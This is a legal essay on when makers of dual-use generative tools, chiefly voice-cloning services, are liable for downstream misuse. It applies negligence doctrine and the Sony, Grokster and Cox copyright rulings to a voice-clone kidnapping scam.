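# When Developers of Dual-Use Generative Tools Should Bear Liability for Downstream Misuse

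## The developer, the misuser and the case for making developers pay

A dual-use generative tool is software that produces realistic speech, images or video and has substantial lawful uses, but can also be used to cause harm. A voice model can dub an actor into another language or preserve the voice of someone losing their speech to illness, but a fraudster can use the same model to imitate a stranger's child. The rules on developer liability determine when the company that built the tool must compensate people harmed by someone else's misuse of it. In the United States, most of these rules come from tort law, the largely judge-made law that lets victims of civil wrongs claim compensation. Others come from copyright law and a few recent state statutes. Courts have only begun to apply these rules to generative AI.

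In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter Sarah, sobbing that she was scared. Over the next five hours she followed a supposed kidnapper's instructions and wired $5,400 to Mexico. According to Landes, in *AI Scammers Clone Daughter's Voice, Mother Wires $5,400 in Fake Kidnapping*, the callers had cloned the voice from audio on her daughter's social media.

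Suppose the callers got their clone commercially. A developer trains a voice model, and another company pays for access to it and sells a cloning app. A caller signs up under a false name, uploads a clip and types the words he wants. Del Mastro could sue the caller for fraud, and would very likely win if she could find him. She could also sue the app company for letting a customer clone a voice without checking that its owner had agreed, and the developer for supplying a company that didn't check. Sarah might have a claim too, since somebody copied her voice. The platform that carried the clip and the firm that moved the money are other possible defendants, though a federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from most claims over what their users post.

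### The developer's own wrong and somebody else's

A lawyer for Del Mastro could argue that the developer itself did something wrong, either by acting carelessly (negligence) or by putting a dangerous product on the market (product liability). Neither claim requires that the developer knew the caller existed. Alternatively, the lawyer could argue secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for a wrong that another committed. That would require proving the caller's fraud, and also that the developer either knew of the fraud and helped or set out to encourage fraud of that kind. The main version is called contributory liability in copyright law and usually aiding and abetting elsewhere in tort. Secondary liability is hard to establish against a developer that never tried to attract fraudsters and didn't know about this one.

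Negligence and product liability overlap, but a jury judges the company's conduct in a negligence case and the thing it sold in a product liability case. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) counts the focus on the product as an advantage, because outsiders can inspect a product more easily than a developer's "often-opaque practices". No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, however, and Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today. This section therefore examines negligence in detail.

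### How a negligence claim runs

A plaintiff generally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough legal connection between the breach and the injury, and damage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, taught 199 mock jurors plain versions of the middle three: whether a party taking reasonable care would have acted this way, whether the harm would have happened without the act, and whether the harm was foreseeable.

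Del Mastro's claim is weakest on duty. American courts readily find a duty to avoid physically injuring people, but they recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Her case for a duty would be stronger if the shock of the call had given her a heart attack. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty for AI models whose behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. That does not fit a voice tool that reads out a criminal's script very well, since the criminal commits the fraud. His alternative, a duty based on what consumers and third parties can legitimately expect of a safe model, would suit her better. The European Union's strict liability for AI products (liability without proof of carelessness), which Nguyen and colleagues say applies to products released from 9 December 2026, would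 probably not help her, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

Courts also use the duty requirement to protect ordinary sellers. They have held, for example, that a car dealer need not check whether a customer has a valid driving licence, and Ramakrishnan reads such rulings as a deliberate limit on sellers' liability. An app company would cite these rulings, but Del Mastro would answer that a dealer cannot see how a car is used after the sale, whereas the app company produces every clone on its own servers.

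Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for breach, a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Scholars dispute the formula, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), but it makes the trade-off visible. In an invented example, one clone in 10,000 is used in a fraud the size of Del Mastro's, so the expected loss is 54 cents per clone. A consent check that stops half of those frauds saves 27 cents. If the check costs ten cents, leaving it out is careless. But if the check also drives away one lawful customer in twenty, each of whom would have got $20 of use from the clone, its full cost is $1.10 and leaving it out looks reasonable. Most arguments about safeguards concern this loss to lawful customers, which is harder to measure than the cost of the check itself.

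The availability of substitutes complicates factual causation. The OECD, in *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), classified the Martinez case as an AI incident because the imitation directly caused the deception. A court would ask the narrower question of whether the fraud would have happened without this company's carelessness. If the caller could have gone to a rival app or a free download five minutes later, the company will say its carelessness made no difference. It would also point out that fraudsters were placing fake-emergency calls long before anyone could clone a voice.

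Foreseeability is easier for her to prove. *Acting with AI* (2026) is concerned with language models, whose developers cannot predict which false statement a model will produce or which steps an agent will take. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was predictable, and with voice cloning it plainly is. The notice that accompanies Microsoft's speech model *VibeVoice* (2025) lists impersonation and fraud among its risks. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted 22,364 complaints involving AI and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. Calls imitating a relative in distress accounted for only a little over $5 million of those losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*, though victims do not report every loss.

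The remaining question is whether the caller's own act breaks the legal chain between the company's carelessness and the injury. A later act by someone else that breaks this chain is called an intervening act (*novus actus interveniens*), and a deliberate crime is the classic example. The modern American position is less generous to defendants. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars, a later act does not break the chain if it falls within the risk that made the defendant careless in the first place. The app company should check consent because people will clone voices to deceive, so the caller's deception falls within the risk the company ran. If the company had instead been careless in letting the app play audio loud enough to damage hearing, the fraud would fall outside that risk and the company would not be liable for it.

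Cases where the user defeats a safeguard are harder. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that a user's malicious prompt can break the chain of causation, though a developer whose tool was very easy to exploit may still face contributory liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would reserve the defence for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a developer could install a flimsy safeguard and blame whoever got past it. Both are scholars' proposals and bind no court, but a jury could distinguish a tick-box from a serious barrier.

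Even a successful plaintiff may collect very little. Suppose a jury puts 90% of the fault on the caller and 10% on the app company. Under proportionate liability, the company owes Del Mastro $540, and she bears the rest because nobody can find the caller. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $5,400 from the company. States differ, and some impose joint liability only on a defendant with more than about half the fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. In their experiment, they found almost no sign that jurors would then invent a little fault for whichever defendant has money. One scenario was a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, written so that the company had no causal role. In one group of 52 judgments on it, 44 put no fault on the company.

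Across four scenarios, the study's participants made 97 judgments that put some of the fault on the AI system. When they learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user, rather than to the company, in 71 of those judgments. The number falls to 26 of 95 after allowing for participants who scaled up everyone's share. The participants were online volunteers who each read one paragraph, so these results are weak evidence of how real verdicts would turn out. Still, they suggest that people do not automatically blame a company for the fault they assign to its AI system.

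### What the developer can still see and stop

How much care a court can reasonably expect depends on how the developer supplies the model. With a hosted service, the developer controls the servers that run the model and handle every request. Ramakrishnan lists the measures this allows: automated and human monitoring for suspicious patterns, checks on a user's age or professional identity, safeguards trained into the model, and account suspension. He calls them "decidedly imperfect" but thinks they give substantial protection. In the Martinez example, a developer running its own service could notice an account that clones dozens of unrelated voices and feeds each one a ransom script, and could keep the logs that identify the customer.

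Licensed access puts a licensee between the developer and the users. If the licensee's software sends requests to the developer's servers through an API, the developer can watch the traffic and cut the licensee off, though it may not know who the licensee's customers are. If the licensee runs its own copy of the model, the developer knows only what the contract obliges the licensee to report. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that licenses its model to a university, which carelessly adapts it into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases. He would not hold the developer liable unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. A developer that licenses a voice model to an app with no consent check arguably has such a reason when it signs the license.

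With open weights, anybody can download the trained parameters and run the model privately. A user with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see how the model is used or recall it. Microsoft released VibeVoice's text-to-speech model openly on 25 August 2025 and took the code down on 5 September, after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then a copy was already circulating. For open weights, reasonable care therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer tested before release and whether it should have published the model at all. Ramakrishnan weighs the risk against real benefits, including that outside researchers can examine the model and that a few large companies have less control over the market.

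### The cheapest party to prevent the harm

The case for making developers pay starts with the difficulty of recovering money from anyone else. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, argue that victims can rarely identify the people who make deepfakes, and that those people usually have no money to pay a judgment. Section 230 protects the platforms. That leaves the companies that build the tools, which earn the profits and which the paper describes as best placed to add safeguards. The paper is about sexual deepfakes, but a caller in another country is at least as hard to identify and collect from.

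This argument rests on an older idea from the economics of law, usually credited to Guido Calabresi. If the law puts the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, that party will take the precautions worth taking. A developer can build a consent check once and apply it to every customer, while each family would have to learn to distrust a voice it has known for decades. A developer can also buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers through its prices. Justice Roger Traynor made this argument for strict product liability in a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle. But whether the developer is best placed depends on the facts, and sometimes it will not be. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer for an hour might stop more of these frauds than any voice company could.

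Ramakrishnan makes the main counterargument, that a developer captures only part of the value of lawful use. Suppose each clone brings the developer $1 in profit, brings $20 of benefit to people who pay it nothing, and causes an expected $2 in fraud losses. Society gains $19 per clone, but a developer that has to pay for every fraud loses $1 per clone, so it withdraws the feature or locks it down. Raising the price solves most of the problem when the people who benefit are paying customers, but it doesn't help when the tool is a free download or the benefit goes to people who never buy anything.

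His examples concern general-purpose models. In one, a beginner learns to code from a model and uses that skill to empty someone's crypto wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for that merely because it released the model. He adds that the range of possible misuse is so wide that a developer can neither foresee it nor easily insure against it. He concedes that the maker of a narrow model has an easier job, which I think matters a great deal for voice cloning and similar tools.

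 The foreseeable misuses of a cloning app make a short list, and an insurer could price them.

He also rejects the view that developers should owe nothing. Some in the industry hold that liability should attach only to specific applications and never to the underlying model, a position he calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". With the same $1 of profit and $20 of outside benefit, a developer that never pays will go on selling even when the expected fraud reaches $30 a clone, more than the total benefit. Negligence is a middle course, because the jury can count the lawful benefits when it decides whether a missing safeguard was unreasonable. Its drawback is that a developer may not learn what counted as reasonable until after the verdict.

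Courts dealing with dual-use tools repeatedly ask whether the developer intended the misuse and whether the design was unreasonable, given what the developer knew and could have changed. Intent mostly decides secondary liability, and the evidence for it comes from advertisements, internal messages and the customers a company chose to pursue. Design decides most claims about the developer's own conduct, and the evidence for it is technical, covering what safeguard was available, what it would have cost and how many lawful users it would have turned away. A company can be cleared on one question and still lose on the other. Judges have worked longest on intent, in copyright suits that began with the home video recorder.

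## Video recorders, file sharing and internet access: the copyright cases

Copyright owners can't practically sue the millions of people who copy films and songs at home, so they have repeatedly sued the companies that supply the means of copying. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, but judges created that liability. In 1984, 2005 and 2026, the Supreme Court decided how far it extends when a product or service has both lawful and unlawful uses.

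### The Betamax and its lawful uses

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that could tape one television channel while its owner watched another. The studios wanted damages from Sony and a court order to stop it from making the machines, arguing that Sony supplied them knowing that customers would use them to infringe copyright. They sought nothing from the people who did the taping, including the one owner they named as a defendant, who was a client of their own law firm.

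Both sides surveyed several hundred owners of video recorders. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), most owners taped a programme, watched it once later and then erased it, a practice known as time-shifting. In Sony's survey, sport made up 7.3% of all recording, and representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to home taping. Fred Rogers, the children's television host, did not object either. The law professor Tyler Ochoa suggests in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that Rogers's testimony may have decided the case.

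Sony won at trial and lost on appeal. The appeals court reasoned that people bought the machine to copy television and that virtually all television was copyrighted, and it suggested that Sony might have to pay a continuing royalty. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony 5–4. The justices had at first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice O'Connor reconsidered and the Court heard the case again. Manufacturers had sold about 800,000 home recorders in the United States by the trial and about 10 million by the time the case reached the justices.

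Justice Stevens took his rule from patent law's "staple article of commerce" doctrine. Under that doctrine, a patent owner cannot stop the sale of an ordinary component just because some buyers use it to infringe, since that would give the owner control over goods the patent doesn't cover. Stevens held that selling copying equipment is likewise not contributory infringement if people widely use the equipment for legitimate purposes, or even if it is merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The Betamax met this test on two grounds. Many copyright owners did not object to time-shifting, which is taping a broadcast to watch later, and time-shifting at home was fair use, meaning copying the law allows without permission, even when the owner did object.

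Sony was in an easier position than a company with a hosted AI tool for two reasons. Its only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale, and it supplied a machine, not the programmes. The second fact distinguished it from the film producer in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which had made an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*, advertised it for public showing and sold it to dealers who passed it on to theatres. The Supreme Court held the producer liable for the theatres' infringement, and Stevens explained in *Sony* that the producer had supplied "the work itself". A hosted voice service keeps dealing with its customers after they sign up, and its own servers produce the speech they order.

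### What proved inducement in *Grokster*

File sharing raised a harder problem because the supplier might want its users to infringe. Napster, the first popular service, kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners were likely to win against Napster, since it could search the index and bar users who infringed. Napster soon shut down. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let users find and copy each other's files without a central index, so neither company could see what any particular user copied. The film studio MGM and other copyright owners sued both companies, and a statistician MGM hired found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted works. The companies disputed the figure but conceded that most downloads infringed.

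The lower courts cleared Grokster and StreamCast because their file-sharing software had some lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays or music that bands gave away, and the companies did not know of specific infringements at a time when they could have stopped them. In June 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement, as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps, is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever the product's lawful uses. Justice Souter explained that *Sony* only prevents courts from presuming bad intent from the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. Courts can still consider other evidence of intent.

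Much of the evidence in *Grokster* concerned the customers the companies were trying to attract. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program to reach Napster's users. One of its executives wrote that the company was positioned to "capture the flood" of 32 million people who would want an alternative if a court closed Napster. A draft advertisement that mentioned the possible closure included the line "What will you do to get around it?" StreamCast's chief technology officer said that the goal was to get sued, because a lawsuit would put the company in the news. StreamCast also tracked how many songs by certain commercial artists its network carried, and its software let users search for "Top 40" songs, which were bound to be copyrighted.

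There was less evidence against Grokster. The company apparently took its name from Napster's, put hidden codes in its website to catch people searching for Napster, and sent a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music. Both companies also answered users who wrote in for help playing films they had copied.

Some of StreamCast's advertisements may never have reached the public, but the Court held that this did not matter on these facts because the drafts still showed the company's purpose.

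The justices also considered that neither company had tried to develop a filter for copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring the network. Both companies sold advertising that appeared while the software ran, so more copying brought in more revenue. The Court treated the failure to prevent infringement and the advertising revenue as support for the direct evidence of unlawful intent, and would not have inferred intent from either one alone. That limit protects ordinary businesses, since almost any company earns more when people use its product more, and many do little to police their customers.

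*Grokster* did not settle how much lawful use a product needs to protect its distributor from liability when there is no evidence of inducement. Justice Ginsburg, writing for three justices, found the companies' evidence of lawful sharing to be little more than anecdotes. Justice Breyer, also writing for three, thought a lawful share of about 10% was enough, because it was close to the roughly 9% of taping that copyright owners had authorised in *Sony*. The other three justices took no position.

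### *Cox* and the 163,148 notices

Meanwhile the lower courts were applying a broader rule from a 1971 case about concert promotion. A company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it, even if it had not encouraged anyone to infringe. Congress seemed to assume something similar in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gave internet companies a "safe harbor" from liability if, among other things, they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Under the broader rule, copyright owners could give a company the required knowledge by sending it notices of infringement.

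Sony Music, which belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the Betamax, and other record companies sued Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, their contractor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address that someone had used to share copyrighted music. Cox sent warnings, then suspended accounts, and considered termination after 13 notices. In that period it ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, but to hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which employees were reluctant to lose subscribers' money. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

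A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld contributory liability, because Cox had kept providing internet service to customers it knew would infringe. On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined Justice Thomas's opinion, which sets the current rule.

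Under that rule, a service provider is contributorily liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts" (inducement) or that the service is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses" (tailored to infringement). Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough to make a provider liable, even if it does too little to stop them. Cox won on both points because it had discouraged infringement and people use internet access for many other things.

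Inducement comes from *Grokster* and tailoring from *Sony*, so the new part of the rule is that these are the only two routes to liability. Ochoa points out that the majority took its wording on tailoring from Ginsburg's opinion for three justices in *Grokster*, and that she did not suggest there were only two routes. Thomas justified the limit by noting that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly. Because Congress had not done so in the Copyright Act, the Court would not extend liability beyond its own precedents.

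Ochoa's other objection matters more for AI. He argues that the majority failed to address the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which Betamax buyers would infringe, but Cox had a continuing relationship with every subscriber and could decide whether to keep serving them after receiving an infringement notice. In April 2025, almost a year before *Cox*, a federal judge in New York relied partly on such a relationship when he let the *New York Times* pursue a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft over what ChatGPT's users generate. On a literal reading of *Cox*, that relationship no longer helps a plaintiff who cannot also show inducement or tailoring.

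Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other forms of secondary liability, in particular aiding and abetting. She argued that the majority had misread its own cases. *Sony* recognised secondary liability even though the Copyright Act does not mention it, because nearly every area of law has some version of it, and *Grokster* expressly left room for other fault-based rules from the common law. She also thought the majority had upset a bargain Congress made in 1998. Providers have little reason to qualify for the safe harbor if they face no liability for serving known infringers, and Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would no longer do anything. Thomas answered that the 1998 act created defences and no new liability. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Congress would write a defence that nobody needed.

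Sotomayor's test is still demanding. The company must intend to help the wrongdoer succeed, although a court may infer that intent if the company knew the wrong was substantially certain to follow. Cox did not know enough to meet this test, because a notice identified a connection rather than a person, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of the connections belonged to universities, hospitals or smaller internet providers with thousands of users. SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, called the disagreement between the two opinions narrow. That is fair for internet access, but the disagreement could matter more for a company that generates speech on its own servers, because it usually knows far more about what each customer is doing.

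### Three voice-cloning firms

If a court applied the *Cox* rule to voice cloning, replacing copyright infringement with unlawful imitation of a real person, the results for three hypothetical firms would be quite different.

A hypothetical firm sells an app for impersonating celebrities. Its advertisements promise that listeners will never know the difference, its menu lists film stars who have not agreed to appear, and its support staff help a customer make a clone of an actor sound more convincing on the phone. These facts are close to the evidence in *Grokster*, and the firm would probably be liable for inducement once a customer had used the app unlawfully. The firm would say that it was selling parody, some of which is lawful without consent, and the exact words of the advertisements would matter. Sony had urged Betamax buyers to "build a library" of programmes, but this did not count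 against it because building a library was not necessarily infringement. The firm could make a similar defence of an advertisement for comic impressions at a birthday party.

Even when the evidence is clear, inducement makes a firm liable only for the kind of misuse it encouraged. If a customer uses the celebrity app to imitate a stranger's daughter in a ransom call, the firm can argue that its advertisements encouraged people only to pose as film stars. The parent would need evidence of a broader purpose, such as a tutorial on using any voice to deceive a suspicious relative.

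The second firm sells a neutral dubbing tool that translates training videos and films while keeping the original speaker's voice. Most of its customers are honest, but every month it receives hundreds of complaints that others are cloning people without permission, and nobody at the firm reads them. Under *Cox* it is not liable. Dubbing is a commercially significant lawful use, the firm never promoted imitation without consent, and ignoring complaints amounts at most to knowledge and inaction. The Court did not make the warnings Cox sent a condition of winning. It mentioned them while explaining why there was no inducement, though a plaintiff could argue that they counted in Cox's favour and that this firm sent none.

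Internal messages would help the plaintiff only if they showed an intent to encourage misuse. Cox employees' desire to keep subscribers' money did not make the company liable. An email at the dubbing firm saying that abusive customers pay on time is similar. An email proposing to advertise on a forum where fraudsters trade tips would be evidence of inducement.

Justice Sotomayor's test could produce a different result, depending on what the complaints contain. The firm learns almost nothing from a complaint saying only that someone has used the tool to clone the writer's voice. If the complaint identifies the account, includes the recordings and reports that the calls are continuing, the firm can compare the voices, read the scripts and see who is paying. Unlike Cox, it doesn't face the difficulty of shared connections, though the customer may have given a false name. If the firm keeps serving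 that account, a jury might infer that it intended to help. Ochoa expects copyright owners to argue even under *Cox* that specific knowledge of this kind proves inducement. He notes that one court has already distinguished the decision on similar grounds, which he calls tenuous.

The third firm's app only clones voices without consent. A customer types in a telephone number, the app records the voicemail greeting, and a minute later it returns a clone of the speaker's voice. Customers cannot upload recordings, and nobody asks the owner of the number for permission. This firm is the best candidate for liability on the ground that its service is tailored to misuse, and the plaintiff would not need advertisements or emails as evidence.

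Even so, the firm has an argument, because the test concerns what a service is capable of. A customer could enter his own number, and a widow could enter her late husband's to keep his voice. The plaintiff would answer that such uses are neither substantial nor commercially significant, since hardly anyone would pay for this app for those purposes when ordinary cloning tools serve them better. If one customer in ten had such a purpose, the firm could rely on Breyer's view in *Grokster*, and the Court has never decided between his view and Ginsburg's. The firm might also add a button for cloning one's own voice and claim that it now sells a dual-use tool. That would help less under some newer state laws on AI tools, which apply instead to tools primarily designed for misuse.

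Most commercial voice companies are much more like the dubbing firm than the other two. If Deborah Del Mastro sued the company whose app was used to imitate her daughter, the company would very likely avoid secondary liability under the *Cox* rule, unless she found evidence that it had tried to attract people like her caller.

### Where the copyright rules stop

A fraud victim's lawyer would first point out that *Cox* doesn't govern her case. The decision interprets the Copyright Act, and it limits liability mainly because Congress had not expressly provided for more. A fraud victim would usually sue under state tort law, which judges can still develop. State judges may share the worry about making ordinary sellers police their customers, but they don't have to limit liability just because a federal copyright statute doesn't provide for more.

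The sums at stake also differ. Copyright owners can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving their losses, which is how a dispute over music downloads led to a billion-dollar verdict. Thomas's opinion does not rest on the size of the award, but a rule that bases liability on knowledge is much more alarming for a company when each notice could lead to damages on that scale than when a victim recovers the $5,400 she lost.

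Other areas of federal law have not adopted the *Cox* rule either. In trademark law, a 1982 Supreme Court decision makes a manufacturer liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa notes that this is nearly the standard the Court has now rejected for copyright, and predicts that trademark defendants will use *Cox* to attack it and the appeals courts will disagree. For now, an actor whose cloned voice appears to endorse a frying pan might do better with a trademark claim than a record company would with a copyright claim, at least against a dubbing firm that ignored his letters.

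Copyright protects original works fixed in a tangible form, so it can cover a recording of a person speaking but not the voice itself. The Copyright Act allows others to imitate the sounds in a recording, provided they make new sounds rather than copy the recorded ones. Del Mastro's daughter may own the copyright in the clips she posted, and the callers may have infringed it if they uploaded one to a cloning service. But that claim would cover only the copying of the clip, and would not compensate her mother for a fraud committed with newly generated speech. Claims over the voice itself rest mostly on state laws that protect a person's name and likeness.

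Finally, a generator makes the output itself, whereas the Betamax copied what its owner chose, at home, and Cox carried data between other people's computers. When a customer asks a hosted model for a well-known song in a cloned voice, the company's servers produce the infringing recording. The copyright owner can then argue that the company is a direct infringer. Direct liability requires neither knowledge nor intent, so *Cox* would be no defence. The company would reply that the customer chose the song and requested the copy, as with a photocopier, and that courts generally require some deliberate act of copying by the defendant. The photocopier comparison doesn't fit well, because a photocopier needs an original on the glass, while a model can produce a recognisable song from a typed request because its developer trained it on music.

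*Cox* does not change the law of vicarious liability, which requires no knowledge of the infringement but applies only if the defendant has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Cox escaped vicarious liability on appeal because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that point. A voice company that charges by the minute of generated audio is more exposed because it earns money from every unlawful minute. It can also suspend the account, which most courts accept as enough control. A developer that publishes open weights has no such control and may collect no fee, so it is much less exposed.

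### Replacing *Sony* with a test of reasonable design

That difference gives developers a bad incentive. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and ban abusers, but this control exposes it to vicarious liability. If it releases the weights and gives up that control, it can present itself as the modern equivalent of a Betamax seller.

In 2007, the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued that the Supreme Court was wrong to borrow from patent law in *Sony*. They preferred the reasonable alternative design test from product liability, under which a court would ask whether a feasible change to the product would have reduced infringement without too much harm to lawful users. They thought Sony would have won anyway, since the available changes to the Betamax would have spoiled it for lawful users and done little for the studios.

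A 2025 proposal, written while *Cox* was still pending, adapts this test to generative AI. A court would ask whether the developer left out a reasonable, available safeguard that would have reduced foreseeable infringement, and substantial lawful use would no longer decide the case. Because a hosted model is partly a service, the court would examine the company's processes as well as its software. It would consider whether the developer attacked its own model before release to find weaknesses, filtered requests and outputs, tracked and cut off repeat offenders, and let outside researchers examine the system. In one version, Congress would enact the test and give developers that meet it some protection from vicarious liability, so that keeping control no longer increases their legal risk. Courts might also adopt the test on their own, without that protection.

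The dubbing firm wins under *Cox* because dubbing is lawful and the firm encouraged nobody to misuse the tool. It would probably lose under the design test, because the plaintiff could show that a staff member reading complaints for an hour a day would have found the worst accounts, with almost no burden on honest customers. A claim that the firm should have required proof of consent would be harder to decide, because some film studios want to dub actors who are dead or hard to reach.

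The test has its own problems. Safeguards change quickly, so a court must work out what was available on the day of release, and developers hold much of the evidence and keep it secret. Small companies might struggle to meet a standard set by large ones. Customers want safe products, but some would prefer a tool that doesn't refuse to copy, so the market gives developers less reason to install copyright safeguards than it gives carmakers to install brakes.

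*Cox* is the stronger objection to a design test, which would make a company liable for failing to take precautions. The Court held there that insufficient action to prevent infringement cannot support contributory liability, even when the company knows about the infringement. The law firm Fenwick, in *Knew It But Didn't Stop It*, reads the decision as limiting contributory liability to the grounds in *Sony* and *Grokster*. On that reading, lower courts can't adopt the design test for contributory infringement, and the Supreme Court could do so only by retreating from an opinion that seven justices joined. The absence of a filter can still support other evidence of intent, as it did in *Grokster*, but it isn't enough by itself.

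Congress could still enact the test for copyright, though Ochoa doubts that it could agree on any change to secondary liability that would satisfy the major interest groups. The obstacle is smaller for a cloned voice, because a state judge hearing a negligence or product liability claim can already ask what safeguard was available and what it would have cost, and nothing in *Cox* prevents this.

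## Twitter, gun makers and the limits of aiding and abetting

The *Cox* rule applies only to copyright. In other areas, a victim of fraud, harassment or violence who wants to hold a company liable for someone else's wrong usually has to prove aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting means knowingly and substantially helping another person commit a wrong, with the aim that it succeed. Courts disagree about how strictly to require that aim in civil cases. The Supreme Court applied the test to social networks in 2023 and to gun makers in 2025, and ruled unanimously for the companies both times.

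Much of the modern law on aiding and abetting comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch broke into houses at night, and his partner, Linda Hamilton, kept his books and helped launder the proceeds. During one break-in Welch killed a man named Halberstam. Hamilton was not there and did not know that Welch planned a burglary that night, but the federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death because she knew in general terms that she was helping with property crime at night, and violence was a foreseeable risk of it. In 2016 Congress named the decision as the framework for a new right to sue anyone who aids and abets certain terrorist attacks on Americans by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

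### Why the nightclub claim failed

Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian citizen, died in 2017 when the Islamic State (ISIS) attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. His family used the 2016 law to sue Twitter, Facebook and Google. According to Howe's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, the family claimed that the companies knew their platforms were important to ISIS and still failed to keep its material off them. It also alleged that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS material to the users most likely to be interested in it, and that Google shared revenue with the group. The family did not allege that ISIS planned the attack on any of the platforms, or that the attacker had ever used one.

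Justice Thomas, who later wrote *Cox*, rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. ISIS had opened accounts and posted material like anyone else, and Thomas called the companies' relationship with it "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". He pointed out that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that this doesn't make the phone company an accomplice. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, he reasoned that all content went through the companies' algorithms, so matching some ISIS videos with some users did not turn passive assistance into active help.

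The remaining complaint was that the companies had not done enough to remove ISIS. The common law rarely holds people liable for failing to stop a wrong unless they had a separate duty to act. Thomas left open the possibility of liability for inaction, but he would have required strong evidence of both knowledge and help, and the family had strong evidence of neither.

Thomas also reasoned that aiding and abetting normally concerns a particular wrong, so the family had to connect the platforms to the attack that killed Alassaf, not just to ISIS in general. In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, a later case from the Washington appeals court, Judge Pillard (2026) explained that strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of help, and vice versa. How closely the help is connected to the wrong determines how much of both the plaintiff needs. If ISIS had coordinated the attack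 through the platforms, the link might have been close enough for weaker evidence to suffice. Without any concrete link, the family had to show support so pervasive that the companies were practically partners of ISIS. Requiring less would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

### Mexico's claim against the gun makers

Mexico has a single gun store, and its government says that 70% to 90% of the guns police recover at crime scenes there came from the United States (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for billions of dollars, arguing that they had carelessly allowed traffickers to supply the drug cartels.

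A federal statute blocked that argument. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun companies over crimes others commit with their guns. One exception applies if the company knowingly violated a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm. A manufacturer can violate such a law by aiding and abetting a dealer's illegal sale, so Mexico had to present what was basically a negligence case as one about accomplices.

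On 5 June 2025 Justice Kagan (2025), in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, held that Mexico had not made that case. She applied Judge Learned Hand's test from criminal law, which requires an accomplice to take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold illegally to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods, even if the merchant could do more to prevent it.

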